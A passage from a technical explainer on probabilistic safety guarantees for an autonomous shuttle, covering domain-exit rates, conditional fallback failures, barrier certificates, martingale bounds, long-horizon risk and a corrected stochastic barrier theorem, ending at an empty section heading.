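Suppose the developer tests the fallback by triggering it at random moments during normal service. On most roads it fails, and someone would have been hurt, one time in 200. On cold, wet roads it fails one time in five, but the shuttle spends only 2% of its time on them. The average is

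0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0089,

which is just under one in 100, so the developer reports q = 1/100.

But the shuttle doesn't leave D at random moments. A cold, wet road is a degree or two away from being an icy one, and so it might be where 90% of exits occur. Among actual exits, the probability of harm is then

0.1 × 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.18.

The total rate is about 18 in a million per hour, more than 16 times the reported 1.1, although every test result was accurate. The developer could instead set q to one in five, the worse of the two cases, which gives a limit of about 20 in a million. It could also average over the situations in which exits actually happen, which would give the right total, but only for this route.

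A monitor can also introduce averages into the guarantee. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) extends the approach of Ruchkin and colleagues. It combines the outputs of several monitors, one for each assumption of a proof, into a single estimate of the chance of safety, and it bounds the error of that estimate. One measure of error it uses is expected calibration error, the average gap between a monitor's stated confidence and how often the monitor is right. If this average is one percentage point, the monitor's confidence could still be off by 50 points on 2% of occasions. The low average is of little help if the system is about to leave D on those occasions.

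### Probabilities that share a cause

Suppose the shuttle's fallback is to ask a remote operator over the mobile network to guide it to a safe stopping place. Over a year, this fails one time in 100. That yearly average alone does not justify multiplying λ by one in 100 and reporting one in a million per hour.

A storm can both end the domain and bring down the mobile network. If storms cause a tenth of all exits, and the fallback fails half the time in a storm, then the probability of failure given an exit is

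0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

If each such failure leads to harm, the total rate is 6 in a million per hour instead of 1.1. The developer used the overall probability that the fallback fails, but should have used the probability that it fails given that the shuttle has just left D. The two are equal only if exits and fallback failures are unrelated.

The same condition applies to backup components inside D. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, their combined failure rate is at most 1/n². They suggest that a self-driving car might benefit from this by detecting objects with different sensors, such as lidar, cameras and radar. Different sensors often fail for different reasons, but heavy snow affects both lidar and cameras. Ruchkin and colleagues find a similar problem within a single component. One blurry sonar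 image can produce a false alarm, a missed obstacle and a meaningless distance, so they monitor the assumptions about each component together.

Independent development doesn't guarantee independent failures. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses protection systems in which either of two channels can shut down a reactor. If each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, they may both fail on more than one in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and a failure of one channel is evidence that the demand was hard, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

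Littlewood and Rushby also show that a product can be valid if one channel is simple enough that it may have no design faults. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel has a design fault. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is faulty. The simple channel's design is either faulty or not, regardless of which demand arrives, so the probability of a system failure is at most p_A × p_B. For the shuttle, a hard-wired circuit that applies the brakes when the main computer stops responding might qualify as the simple channel. But their analysis excludes hardware failures, and even a circuit with no design faults can't stop a shuttle quickly on ice.

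Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the uncertainty about both may have a common source. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the requirements for both channels are sound, with p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.001, or that both are flawed, with p_A = 0.01 and p_B = 0.1. The assessor should use the average of the two products, which is about one in 2,000, rather than the product of the two averages, which is about one in 3,900.

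Nuclear engineers have used a product like λq for decades, with damage to the reactor core as the exit and the containment building as the protection against its consequences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Level 3 PRA Project* describes an analysis in stages, in which each stage's result is a conditional input to the next. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the benchmarks are a core damage frequency of at most 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a conditional probability of containment failure of at most 0.1. Together they allow one core accident with a failed containment per 100,000 reactor-years. The NRC applies the 0.1 to the "composite of all core damage sequences", so it is an average and can hide a shared cause of core damage and containment failure. For plants that use ice to condense steam during an accident,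 the NRC's *Inspection Manual* puts the probability of early containment failure below 0.1 if the igniters that burn off hydrogen are available. But a complete loss of power can lead to core damage and also disable the igniters. In 1990 the NRC also asked its staff to make sure that a containment target didn't discourage prevention. A plant that prevents its mildest accidents becomes safer overall, but the average probability of containment failure in the remaining accidents rises. In 2012 the NRC decided to stop using the containment figure for new reactors after they first load fuel.

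### A model that may be wrong at each step

Dalrymple and colleagues include a small calculation of this kind in a footnote, to show how a guarantee can allow for doubts about the world model. As "a very simple example", they take a specification that covers n steps and suppose that the designers have reason to believe the world model is wrong with probability at most η per step. (They write ε for this probability, which is different from the in-domain bound.) If the designers can prove that a policy satisfies the specification relative to the model, they should believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least

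(1 − η)ⁿ.

With one-hour steps, η = 1/10,000 and n = 10, this probability is about 99.9%. The remaining risk of one in a thousand is almost the same as the basic inequality gives for the shuttle's exits when every exit counts as harm. The footnote is in effect that inequality with no harm inside D, q = 1, and a wrong model in place of an exit.

The formula depends on what the proof establishes and on what the designers mean by η:

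- The policy never violates the specification in the model. If the proof only limits the probability of a violation, as ε does, the designers have to add that probability to the risk.
- The limit η holds at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. Suppose a model goes wrong exactly once in ten steps, at a step picked at random. It is wrong with probability 0.1 at each step, and the formula gives a 35% chance that it is never wrong, but the true chance is zero. If η is only a limit for each step taken by itself, the designers can claim no more than 1 − nη. For the shuttle's ten hours, the two expressions differ by less than one in a million.
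- It is clear what being wrong at a step means. If a model gives a 1% chance of a skid and the shuttle skids, the model may still be right. The idea is easier to apply to a model that predicts a range of next states, because it is wrong whenever the actual state falls outside the range.

The formula also treats every error in the model as a violation of the specification. This is safe but pessimistic, since many errors are harmless.

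Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, prove a theorem of the same form and state its premises in full. Their method, SPICE, is for systems that learn by trial and error. It learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Before each action, it checks whether the system could still avoid all unsafe states over the next few steps, and if not, it substitutes the closest action that passes the check. The main premise is that for every state and action, the prediction error exceeds a fixed tolerance with probability below δ. The theorem also requires that some action always passes the check. Under these premises, the system is in a safe state after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^i, for any i up to the number of steps that the check covers. For δ = 1% and the five steps that SPICE looks ahead in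 most of the experiments, that is about 95%.

Like the premise about q, this one covers every state and every action, so it limits the chance of an error at the next step whatever state the system has reached and however it got there. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied without assuming independence. A bound on the average error rate would not justify this. If a model of the shuttle predicts 99% of recorded steps correctly and all its errors are on one icy bend, its error rate on that bend is far above 1%.

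In simulated control tasks, SPICE had 73% fewer safety violations during training than a method that uses a neural network to judge which actions are safe. But it had more violations than that method on a cruise-control task (286) and on one of the obstacle courses (1,861). The theorem doesn't cover the first round of training, when there is no model yet. Anderson and colleagues suggest that their linear approximation and short look-ahead may explain why SPICE did worse on some tasks. Looking further ahead didn't always help, because the model's errors accumulate with each predicted step. Sometimes the errors grew so large that no action passed the check, and SPICE switched to a simple backup controller, which could not always keep the system safe.

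## How can the probability of leaving be bounded?

To use the inequality from the previous section, an engineer needs a figure for P(τ ≤ T), the probability that the shuttle leaves its certified domain D by the end of its shift. One way to get it is to use a mathematical model of how the shuttle moves. This looks circular, because the engineer trusts the model only inside D, where the evidence for it comes from, but uses it to predict departures from D.

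### Stopping the model at the exit

Suppose D requires the shuttle to stay within one metre of the centre of its lane, and a computer corrects the steering ten times a second. Every step up to and including the one that takes the shuttle out of D starts inside D. The model must give the right probabilities for all of these steps, but not for the next one, which might start on a muddy verge.

Mathematicians make this precise with a stopped process, which follows the system up to the exit time τ and then stays where it is. If x_k is the state after k steps, the stopped process is

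x̃_k = x_k for k < τ, and x̃_k = x_τ for k ≥ τ.

The stopped process matches the real system until the first exit from D, then stays where it is. It is therefore outside D at step N exactly when the real system has left D by then, so both have the same exit probability. Bounding that probability doesn't require a model of how the shuttle handles outside D, such as in mud. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, state their bounds for the stopped process because the original process may leave the region they are analysing.

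The exact formula for the exit probability also depends only on steps that begin inside D. Let v_k(x) be the probability that a system at x is already outside D or leaves it within k steps. Outside D, v_k(x) is 1 for every k. Inside D, v_0(x) is 0, and v_{k+1}(x) is the average of v_k over the possible next states. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) starts from this recursion, which is a form of dynamic programming. Because the recursion averages only over steps that begin inside D, two models that agree on those steps give the same exit probability, even if one predicts that a shuttle on the verge recovers and the other that it overturns.

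So there is no circle, but the argument covers only exits that the model can produce. A model of the shuttle's position in its lane contains no snow, and so it gives snow no chance of ending the domain. It also leaves out road closures and broken brake circuits. An engineer can add such things to the model, for instance as a weather variable with some probability of changing from dry to snowy in any ten minutes. Otherwise the engineer has to bound them separately, perhaps from weather and maintenance records, and add the results:

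P(τ ≤ T) ≤ P(the shuttle leaves its lane while all other conditions hold) + P(some other condition fails by T).

Either way, somebody has to have thought of snow.

### Barrier certificates

The recursion for v_k is exact, but a computer has to evaluate it at every state. If six variables describe the shuttle and each can take 100 values, there are 10¹² states. A barrier certificate replaces this calculation with a single function that an engineer can check.

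The function B gives every state a number, which is low in the middle of D and high outside it. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least M everywhere outside D.
- From any state x inside D, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + c.

If all three hold, the probability of leaving D within N steps is at most

(B(start) + cN)/M.

The system can't leave D unless B reaches M, which seldom happens if B starts low and tends to rise slowly. The third condition applies only inside D, where the engineer trusts the model.

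The proof takes a few lines. Follow the stopped process, and after k steps record the quantity

Y_k = B(x̃_k) + c(N − k).

At each step inside D, the first term rises by at most c on average and the second falls by exactly c. After an exit, the first term stays constant and the second still falls. Whatever has happened so far, the expected value of Y at the next step is therefore no greater than its current value, which makes Y a supermartingale. Y starts at B(start) + cN, so its expected value at step N is at most that. Y_N is at least M if the system has left D by then, and at least zero otherwise, so its expected value is at least M times the exit probability. The exit probability is therefore at most (B(start) + cN)/M.

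Ville's inequality, a more general result, bounds the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever exceeds a level M. The bound is the supermartingale's starting value divided by M. For example, someone who brings £1 to a casino, never borrows and plays only games with fair or unfavourable odds has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100.

Kushner studied such bounds in the 1960s as part of a stability theory for random systems. In *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas turned the idea into a method for verifying safety. Their condition for random systems is the case c = 0, in which the expected value of B may never rise, and the bound B(start)/M then holds for all time. This condition often cannot be met. Santoyo and colleagues' earlier paper, *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety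 of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, cites Kushner's result that no such function exists on a bounded set where the noise never vanishes, since the system will eventually leave. Steinhardt and Tedrake allowed the expected value of B to rise by c, but their bound grows with N.

### The same shuttle with different certificates

Let x be the shuttle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive to the left and negative to the right. At each step the steering removes a tenth of the deviation, while bumps and gusts add a random error:

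x′ = 0.9x + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. D is the interval from −1 to 1, and the shuttle starts at 0.

The simplest candidate for a certificate is B = x². The noise has mean zero and variance 0.0025, so the expected value of B after one step is 0.81x² + 0.0025. This exceeds x² by at most 0.0025, so c = 0.0025. Outside D, x² is greater than 1, so M = 1. The probability of leaving D within N steps is therefore at most 0.0025N. This bound reaches 1 after 400 steps, or 40 seconds of driving, and gives no information from then on.

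Now take B = exp(30x²). For Gaussian noise, the expected value after one step is about 1.085 × exp(28.6x²). This exceeds B by the most when the shuttle is about 15 cm from the centre, and even there by slightly less than 0.1. At the edge of D, B is e³⁰, or about 10¹³, and at the start it is 1. The exit probability is therefore at most about

(1 + 0.1N)/10¹³,

which after 400 steps is about 4 in 10¹². The model hasn't changed at all.

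Other choices of B give results in between, or slightly better ones:

| Certificate | Upper limit on the probability of leaving within 400 steps |
|---|---|
| x² | 100% |
| x⁴ | 5% |
| x⁸ | 0.16% |
| exp(30x²) | 4 in 10¹² |
| exp(34x²) | 3 in 10¹³ |
| exp(37x²) | 1 in 10⁹ |

This system is simple enough to check directly. Without the stop at the edge, x would settle into a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.115, so the edge is 8.7 standard deviations away. The chances of being beyond it at each of the 400 steps add up to about 1 in 10¹⁵. (This calculation uses the formula 0.9x outside D too, but what happens after an exit can't change the probability of the exit.) Even the best certificate in the table gives a bound about 260 times too high, and the bound from x² is too loose to be useful. An engineer who tried only x² might wrongly conclude that the steering could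 well let the shuttle drift out of its lane within a minute, when the high bound is due to a poor choice of function.

The x² certificate is still useful because its bound relies only on the mean and variance of the noise, so it holds for noise of any shape. Suppose that most steps have no noise, but about one in 408 has a gust that throws the shuttle 1.01 m sideways. The standard deviation is still 0.05, but the shuttle now leaves its lane within 400 steps with probability 62%. The exponential certificates depend on extreme gusts being as rare as a Gaussian distribution implies. An engineer who has measured the standard deviation carefully may still know very little about such gusts, so the figure of 4 in 10¹² deserves less confidence than the proof alone would suggest.

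If the Gaussian model is right, exp(30x²) limits the chance of drifting out of the lane in an hour (36,000 steps) to about 3.4 in ten billion. The shuttle's overall exit rate λ in the previous section was one in 10,000 per hour. On those numbers, nearly all the risk of leaving D would come from snow, faults and other causes the model omits, so better steering would barely reduce λ.

The bound also depends on where the shuttle starts. From 90 cm off centre, B(start) is already exp(24.3), and the bound is about 1 in 300 however few steps follow. A certificate therefore gives a bound p on the probability of leaving by time T from a given start, not a rate λ that holds everywhere in D. The engineer can use p in place of P(τ ≤ T) in the previous section's inequality for total harm. If the shuttle leaves D and returns, the calculation has to start again from the point where it returns.

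When engineers can't assign a probability to something that matters, they can plan for the worst case. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, combine random inputs with an imagined adversary who picks the next state from a set of possibilities at every step. The barrier condition has to hold even when the adversary makes the most harmful choice. One of their examples is a water tank with random rainfall and a monthly demand somewhere between two limits. They assume the highest demand every month to bound the chance that the tank runs dry, and the lowest demand every month to bound the chance that it overflows.

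Assuming the worst push at every step can make the bound much looser. Suppose the road may slope sideways and push the shuttle up to 2 cm per step in either direction. Under this assumption, exp(30x²) no longer gives a useful bound. The flatter function exp(20x²) does, but its bound on the probability of leaving within 400 steps is about 1.3 in a million. But the engineer then needs no statistics about slopes, only a limit on how steep they are.

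### Finding a certificate by computer

A good B is hard to guess for a vehicle with a dozen variables, so the usual method starts with a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown and uses a computer to find values that satisfy the conditions. Each condition is an inequality that has to hold at infinitely many states, so the computer can't check them one by one. Instead, the method relies on the fact that a sum of squares, such as (x − y)² + (2x + 1)², is never negative. If the computer can write the difference between the two sides of each inequality as a sum of squares, with extra terms that restrict the claim to states inside or outside D, then the inequality holds at all of those states. Searching for such a polynomial is a convex optimisation problem, which existing solvers can handle efficiently.

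Santoyo and colleagues use this method and report that higher-degree polynomials tend to give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. The table shows the same pattern for x², x⁴ and x⁸. Santoyo and colleagues also prefer polynomials to Steinhardt and Tedrake's exponential functions, and polynomials gave tighter bounds in their tests. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes these exponential functions, which resemble exp(30x²). The test results are consistent with the table because a solver can combine terms of several degrees, whereas x⁸ is a single term.

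A neural network can also serve as B. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains such certificates for systems whose controller is also a neural network and whose sensors are noisy. A separate program then checks whether the trained function satisfies the conditions everywhere and, if it doesn't, returns counterexamples for further training. This check is necessary because a function that satisfies the conditions at a million sampled states may violate them at states between those samples.

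Zhi and colleagues also estimate the safety probability by simulation and train the network to bring its bound closer to that estimate. This tightened the bounds by up to 47.5% compared with ordinary training, without changing the systems. The guarantee still comes from the checked conditions, because the simulations only guide the search.

The same conditions can help design a controller. Santoyo and colleagues alternate between improving B and improving the control rule until the bound reaches a target the designer has chosen. A certificate found this way covers the shuttle only with that control rule. If a software update changes the steering, the expected values change too, and somebody has to check the third condition again.

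### Using the pull back towards the centre

The basic bound ignores the fact that when x is large, the steering pulls the shuttle back and x² tends to fall. The constant c describes only the worst place in D, which for x² is the centre of the lane.

Santoyo and colleagues therefore let the limit depend on the state, an idea they credit to Kushner. Scale B so that M = 1, and suppose that from any state in D the expected value after one step is at most

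rB(x) + b,

where r is between 0 and 1 and b is at least 0 but less than 1. There are three cases:

- If r < 1 and b ≤ 1 − r, the exit probability within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − B(start))(1 − b)ᴺ.
- If r < 1 and b > 1 − r, it is at most rᴺB(start) + b(1 − rᴺ)/(1 − r).
- If r = 1, it is at most B(start) + bN, which is the basic bound again.

In the first case, 1 − B can be read as the system's remaining margin. While the system is in D, the expected margin after the next step is at least (1 − b) times the current margin. Because the margin is never more than 1 and none remains after an exit, the expected margin after N steps is a lower bound on the probability that the system has stayed inside.

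For the shuttle with B = x², r is 0.81 and b is 0.0025, so the first case applies. After 400 steps the bound is 1 − 0.9975⁴⁰⁰, or about 63%, instead of 100%. This is still high, but the exit probability reached 62% under the noise with rare gusts, so no method that uses only the mean and variance of the noise could give a much lower bound. For B = exp(30x²), the new formula makes no visible difference, because 1 − (1 − b)ᴺ and bN are almost equal when the exit probability is tiny.

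Chen and colleagues relax the conditions further. Their proof works backwards from the last step and shows at each stage that the certificate's bound is at least the exact exit probability. Outside D the exact probability is 1, so the bound there must be at least 1 at every stage. Earlier methods ensured this by placing the same restrictions on r and b for all systems, which can rule out good certificates. Chen and colleagues show that checking the first and last stages is enough, because the bound for each state outside D either rises throughout or falls throughout.

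The new conditions gave tighter bounds than the standard ones on one of two small test systems. In that system, each step multiplies the state by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5, and the exact probability of leaving the interval from −1 to 1 within 50 steps is about 23%. On the other system, a random walk of 20 steps, both sets of conditions gave identical bounds.

### When single steps can't be too large

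None of these bounds directly uses how much the system varies from step to step. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) uses this information by replacing Ville's inequality with Freedman's inequality.

One can bound the probability of leaving D with a function h that is positive or zero inside D and negative outside, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle. If h doesn't fall on average and can never exceed some maximum, Ville's inequality limits the exit probability to 1 − h(start)/maximum. But distance from an obstacle has no natural maximum, and the bound is the same whether the robot's random movements are small or large.

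Freedman's inequality needs no maximum, but it has two other premises:

- No single step takes h more than δ below its expected value.
- The variance of h in each step, given everything so far, is at most σ².

Let m be the starting value of h. If h may fall by up to c per step on average, subtract cN from m. If its expected value after each step is instead at least a fixed fraction of the current one, multiply m by the Nth power of that fraction. With u = m/δ and w = Nσ²/δ², the exit probability within N steps is at most

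(w/(u + w))^(u + w) × eᵘ.

For example, a robot might start 5 m from an obstacle in a hall where it can never be more than 10 m away. It takes 100 steps, h doesn't fall on average, and no step brings the robot more than 1 m closer to the obstacle than expected.

| Standard deviation per step | Limit from Ville's inequality | Limit from Freedman's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 50% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 m | 50% | 10% |
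| 0.5 m | 50% | 63% |

Freedman's inequality gives a much smaller limit on the probability of leaving for a steady robot, but a larger one for an unsteady robot. Cosner and colleagues prove that its limit is the smaller of the two whenever Nσ² is at most mδ and m is at least about 2.6δ below the maximum. It can also be smaller when these conditions don't hold, so an engineer can calculate both limits and use the lower one.

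The method was applied to a simulated two-legged robot that walks around a circular obstacle, where h is the distance to the obstacle's edge and has no maximum. A safety filter adjusts each step as little as possible while keeping the expected h after the step above a set fraction of its current value. In 5,000 trials for each setting, the robot's failure rates stayed below the theoretical limits.

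When the noise is bounded, the alternative is to assume the worst disturbance at every step, which can be extremely pessimistic. Cosner and colleagues consider a system that keeps 99% of its value at each step and then adds noise of at most 1 in either direction. The value is supposed to stay above zero, but a worst-case analysis for all time guarantees only that it stays above −100. The Freedman bound can give an upper limit on the probability that the value falls below −10 or −20 within a few hundred steps.

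The first premise excludes Gaussian noise, which can in principle produce a step of any size. For such noise, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* derives finite-time bounds that allow unbounded disturbances. An engineer could also argue that the shuttle's noise never exceeds 25 cm in a tenth of a second and cut the distribution off there, but in the lane example this gives a looser bound. With h = 1 − x², the Freedman bound after 400 steps is about 98%, compared with 63% from the method of Santoyo and colleagues. The Freedman bound is looser because it uses the largest variance anywhere in D, and h varies most at the edge of the lane, where the shuttle almost never is.

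### Telling a loose bound from a dangerous system

Suppose the solver returns an upper limit of 40% on the probability that a system leaves D, when it was supposed to certify 1%. The true probability might be 39% or one in a billion, and the upper limit doesn't show which. If an engineer can also prove a lower limit of 35%, no valid certificate can reach 1%, so the system itself has to change.

Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, provide such limits for systems that move in steps. They reverse the inequalities of Chen and colleagues. Their function v is at most 0 inside D and at most 1 outside, and from any state in D its expected value after one step is at least rv(x) + b, where r is non-negative and b can have either sign. The probability of leaving D within N steps is then at least

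rᴺv(start) + b(1 + r + … + rᴺ⁻¹),

provided that the same expression, with any state outside D as the start, is at most 1.

An earlier method by Xue required a function with an upper limit on its values. Polynomials usually have no such limit when the state can be arbitrarily large, so the sum-of-squares search could not be used for those systems. The new conditions drop this requirement. Xue and colleagues tested them on a random walk that starts at −0.9, moves by up to 1 in either direction at each step and leaves its domain when it rises above 0. Using a polynomial of degree 14, they proved that the walk leaves within 10 steps with probability at least 48.6%, and simulations gave 52.1%. With a polynomial of degree 2, they could prove only that the probability is at least zero. In a second test, on a model of two interacting populations, the new conditions gave a lower bound of 18.0% and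 the older method gave 5.6%, compared with 18.6% in simulation.

For continuous time, the same paper instead gives a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches a target by a deadline without first leaving its safe set. Suppose a shuttle has at least a 99% probability of reaching its depot within the hour without first leaving D. Then the probability that it leaves D before arriving is at most 1%. The new conditions require only one function, which can be a polynomial even on an unbounded set, whereas the old conditions required two functions, one of them bounded.

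The choice between steps and continuous time matters for the exit bound too. A model with steps includes the shuttle's position only ten times a second, so it can miss a wheel that crosses the line and returns between steps. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, gives an example in which the difference could be large. A particle in continuous random motion starts within 0.1 of the centre of the interval from −1 to 1. It leaves the interval within one unit of time with a probability of up to 63%, but the probability that it is outside at the end of that time is only 32%, because it often comes back.

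Earlier theorems showed that a certificate proves safety, but they left open whether every safe system has one, so a search could fail on a safe system because no certificate existed. Xue's main result is that a polynomial certificate that depends on both state and time exists if the exit probability is strictly below the required limit from every permitted starting state. If the equations of motion are also polynomials, and polynomial inequalities describe the sets involved, a sum-of-squares search will find a certificate at some finite degree.

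The theorem doesn't specify which polynomial degree will work. An engineer whose search fails at degree 10 can try 12 and then 14, but if the system exceeds the limit, no degree will work and the search will never end. Failure at a particular degree therefore doesn't show whether the system exceeds the limit. The computations can also run into numerical problems before they reach the necessary degree. In the experiments, Xue restricted the polynomial's coefficients to between −100 and 100 to keep the solver stable, and the theorem doesn't cover searches with that restriction.

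The theorem also requires the set to be bounded with a smooth edge, and the noise to act in every direction at every state. Many models of vehicles don't meet the last condition. For example, a gust changes a shuttle's position only by changing its sideways speed, so no noise acts on the position directly. A polynomial certificate may still exist for such a model, but this theorem doesn't guarantee one.

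## What happens over long horizons?

Over a ten-hour shift, the shuttle's total risk of injuring someone is at most 11 in a million. Operators want to run shuttles for years, though, and small hourly risks add up.

### From one shift to a million hours

If the risk of an incident in each hour is at most r, whatever has happened before, the chance of getting through n hours without one is at least (1 − r)ⁿ. The probability of an incident is then at most 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. This bound is almost equal to rn over short horizons but lower than rn over long ones, and it never exceeds 100%.

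The table gives this formula's results for the running example, where ε is one in ten million per hour, λ is one in 10,000 per hour and q is one in 100. The shuttle returns to D after each exit it survives, and every figure is an upper limit.

| Hours of operation | Leaves D at least once | Harm inside D | Harm in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.011% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
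| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 67% |

An operator who knows λ but not q has to count every exit as an injury. The limit on total harm is then about 63% after 10,000 hours, when λT reaches 1, and nearly 100% after a million. Any vehicle meets a limit of 100%, so an exit bound without a bound on q is uninformative over such horizons. With q, the limit of 67% is hardly reassuring, but it does rule out higher levels of harm.

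Most of that 67% comes from returning the shuttle to service after it leaves D. In a million hours it leaves about 100 times, and each time it has a 1% chance of hurting someone. If the operator instead retires the shuttle for good after its first exit, and the exit rate really is one in 10,000 per hour, the shuttle drives for 10,000 hours on average. Its lifetime risk is then at most about 1.1%, however long the horizon.

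At ten hours a day, one shuttle needs 274 years to drive a million hours. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles needs 100 days, and it reaches 10,000 hours on its first day. The table assumes that exits are independent. This is doubtful for a fleet in one city, because a snowstorm takes all the shuttles out of D on the same afternoon. The average number of exits stays the same, but they come in clusters, so more days pass with no exit. A cluster can also make q worse, for example if the fallback is a call to a remote operator and 1,000 shuttles call at once.

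### Noise without an upper limit

Better engineering can lower λ, but in many models nothing can bring it to zero. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, give a short proof for a system with Gaussian noise. Suppose a controller tries to keep the state within a distance B of zero. At each step, the controller moves the state to a point within that range, and noise then shifts it. If the shift is larger than 2B, the state ends up more than B from zero. Gaussian noise produces a shift that large with some positive probability a, however small. The chance of staying within the range for K steps is therefore at most (1 − a)ᴷ, which approaches zero as K grows.

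No controller can avoid this, because it acts before the noise occurs. In an example from Cosner and colleagues, the controller can put the state anywhere, and then noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves it. The state has to stay between −1 and 1. The best choice is always zero, but the state still leaves with a probability of about 32% at each step. The chance that it is still inside after ten steps is 2%.

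Even when a system is certain to leave its domain eventually, the exit can take a very long time. The shuttle that corrects its steering ten times a second, with Gaussian noise of 5 cm per step, will certainly drift out of its lane, but on average this takes about a billion years.

The argument fails if the noise fades. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) considers systems whose expected squared distance from the target shrinks by a constant factor at each step. This can happen when the noise is proportional to the distance, or when its variance decays over time. Suppose a vehicle starts 10 cm from the centre of its lane, the edge is 1 m from the centre, and the expected squared distance falls by 10% per step. The probability of being outside the lane after k steps is at most 0.01 × 0.9ᵏ. Summing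 these bounds over all steps shows that the probability of ever being outside is at most 10%, even though the noise is unbounded.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*, use a similar idea in continuous time. They look for a certificate proving that the probability of any failure after time t falls exponentially with t. They then pick a time after which the remaining probability is negligible, and verify the system only up to that point. Neither method helps a shuttle on an ordinary road, because the wind there doesn't weaken over the years.

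### A corrected theorem

For a while, engineers had a theorem that seemed to promise safety for all time in spite of persistent noise. It appeared in a 2021 paper by Andrew Clark on control barrier functions. So, Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, showed that it is false. (Clark is an author of both papers.)

The theorem uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. According to the theorem, the system stays in the set forever with probability 1 if the controller always keeps h's average rate of change at or above −h. This is correct without noise, because h then shrinks no faster than exponentially and never reaches zero.

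The counterexample is a particle in Brownian motion, which moves randomly and continuously with no preferred direction and no controller. The safe set is everything from zero upwards, and h is the particle's position. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is never below −h inside the set, so the condition holds. But a particle that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of going below zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100. The condition restricts only the average movement, so noise can still carry the particle out of the safe set.

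The proof divides time into intervals that begin and end when h crosses a chosen level, then shows by induction that an inequality holds on each interval. This covers all time only if the crossing times grow without bound. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after first reaching it, so all the later intervals have length zero and the induction does not cover any time after the first crossing.

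So and colleagues repair the theorem with a stricter condition. Let μ be the average rate of change of h and σ the strength of the noise in h. The controller must ensure that

μ ≥ σ²/h − h²α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Near the edge the last term vanishes, so the push back into the set has to grow without limit, roughly like σ²/h. Growing without limit is not enough by itself. A push of σ²/√h also becomes infinite at the edge, but if the noise is constant, the system still has a positive probability of reaching it. With a push of σ²/h, it never does.

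No steering motor can exert unlimited force, so the repaired theorem is of little direct use for a vehicle in persistent wind. Five later papers cited by So and colleagues used the original theorem's guarantee. In *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’* (2025), Clark agrees that the original theorem is incorrect and gives a new proof of a companion theorem, in which the barrier function goes to infinity at the edge. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, cite the correction when they explain why safety for all time is hard to guarantee under Gaussian noise. They instead bound the exit probability over a fixed number of steps.

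### A risk budget for each step

One way to get a finite-horizon bound is to give every step a small risk budget δ. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, require that from every state in the safe set, the controller has an action that works with probability at least 1 − δ. An action works if h at the next step is at least a fixed fraction of its current value, which keeps the system inside. The probability of staying inside for H steps is then at least

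(1 − δ)ᴴ.

To keep the exit probability at or below p over H steps, the designer needs a per-step exit probability δ of at most 1 − (1 − p)^(1/H). The shuttle makes 360,000 steering corrections in a ten-hour shift. If it may leave its lane in at most one shift in 1,000, δ can be at most about 2.8 in a billion.

Meeting budgets this small takes a lot of data. One method that Mestres and colleagues propose checks each action against recorded disturbances, and they give a formula for how many recordings are enough. For the shuttle's δ, with one steering variable and 99% confidence for the whole shift, the formula gives about 13 billion recordings, which would take 42 years to collect at ten a second.

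Their own simulation has a much shorter horizon, in which a four-legged robot walks along a corridor for 20 steps with δ = 0.1. The guaranteed probability of staying inside is at least 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The simulated robot did far better, and the gap is partly because the method works one step at a time and uses limited information about the noise. They also tested a real robot on a slanted, slippery ramp. With their controller, it stayed within the limits in four of five runs, which is too few runs to estimate a failure rate. With no safety filter, or with one that ignored the disturbances, it consistently left the safe area.

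### How exit times depend on the noise

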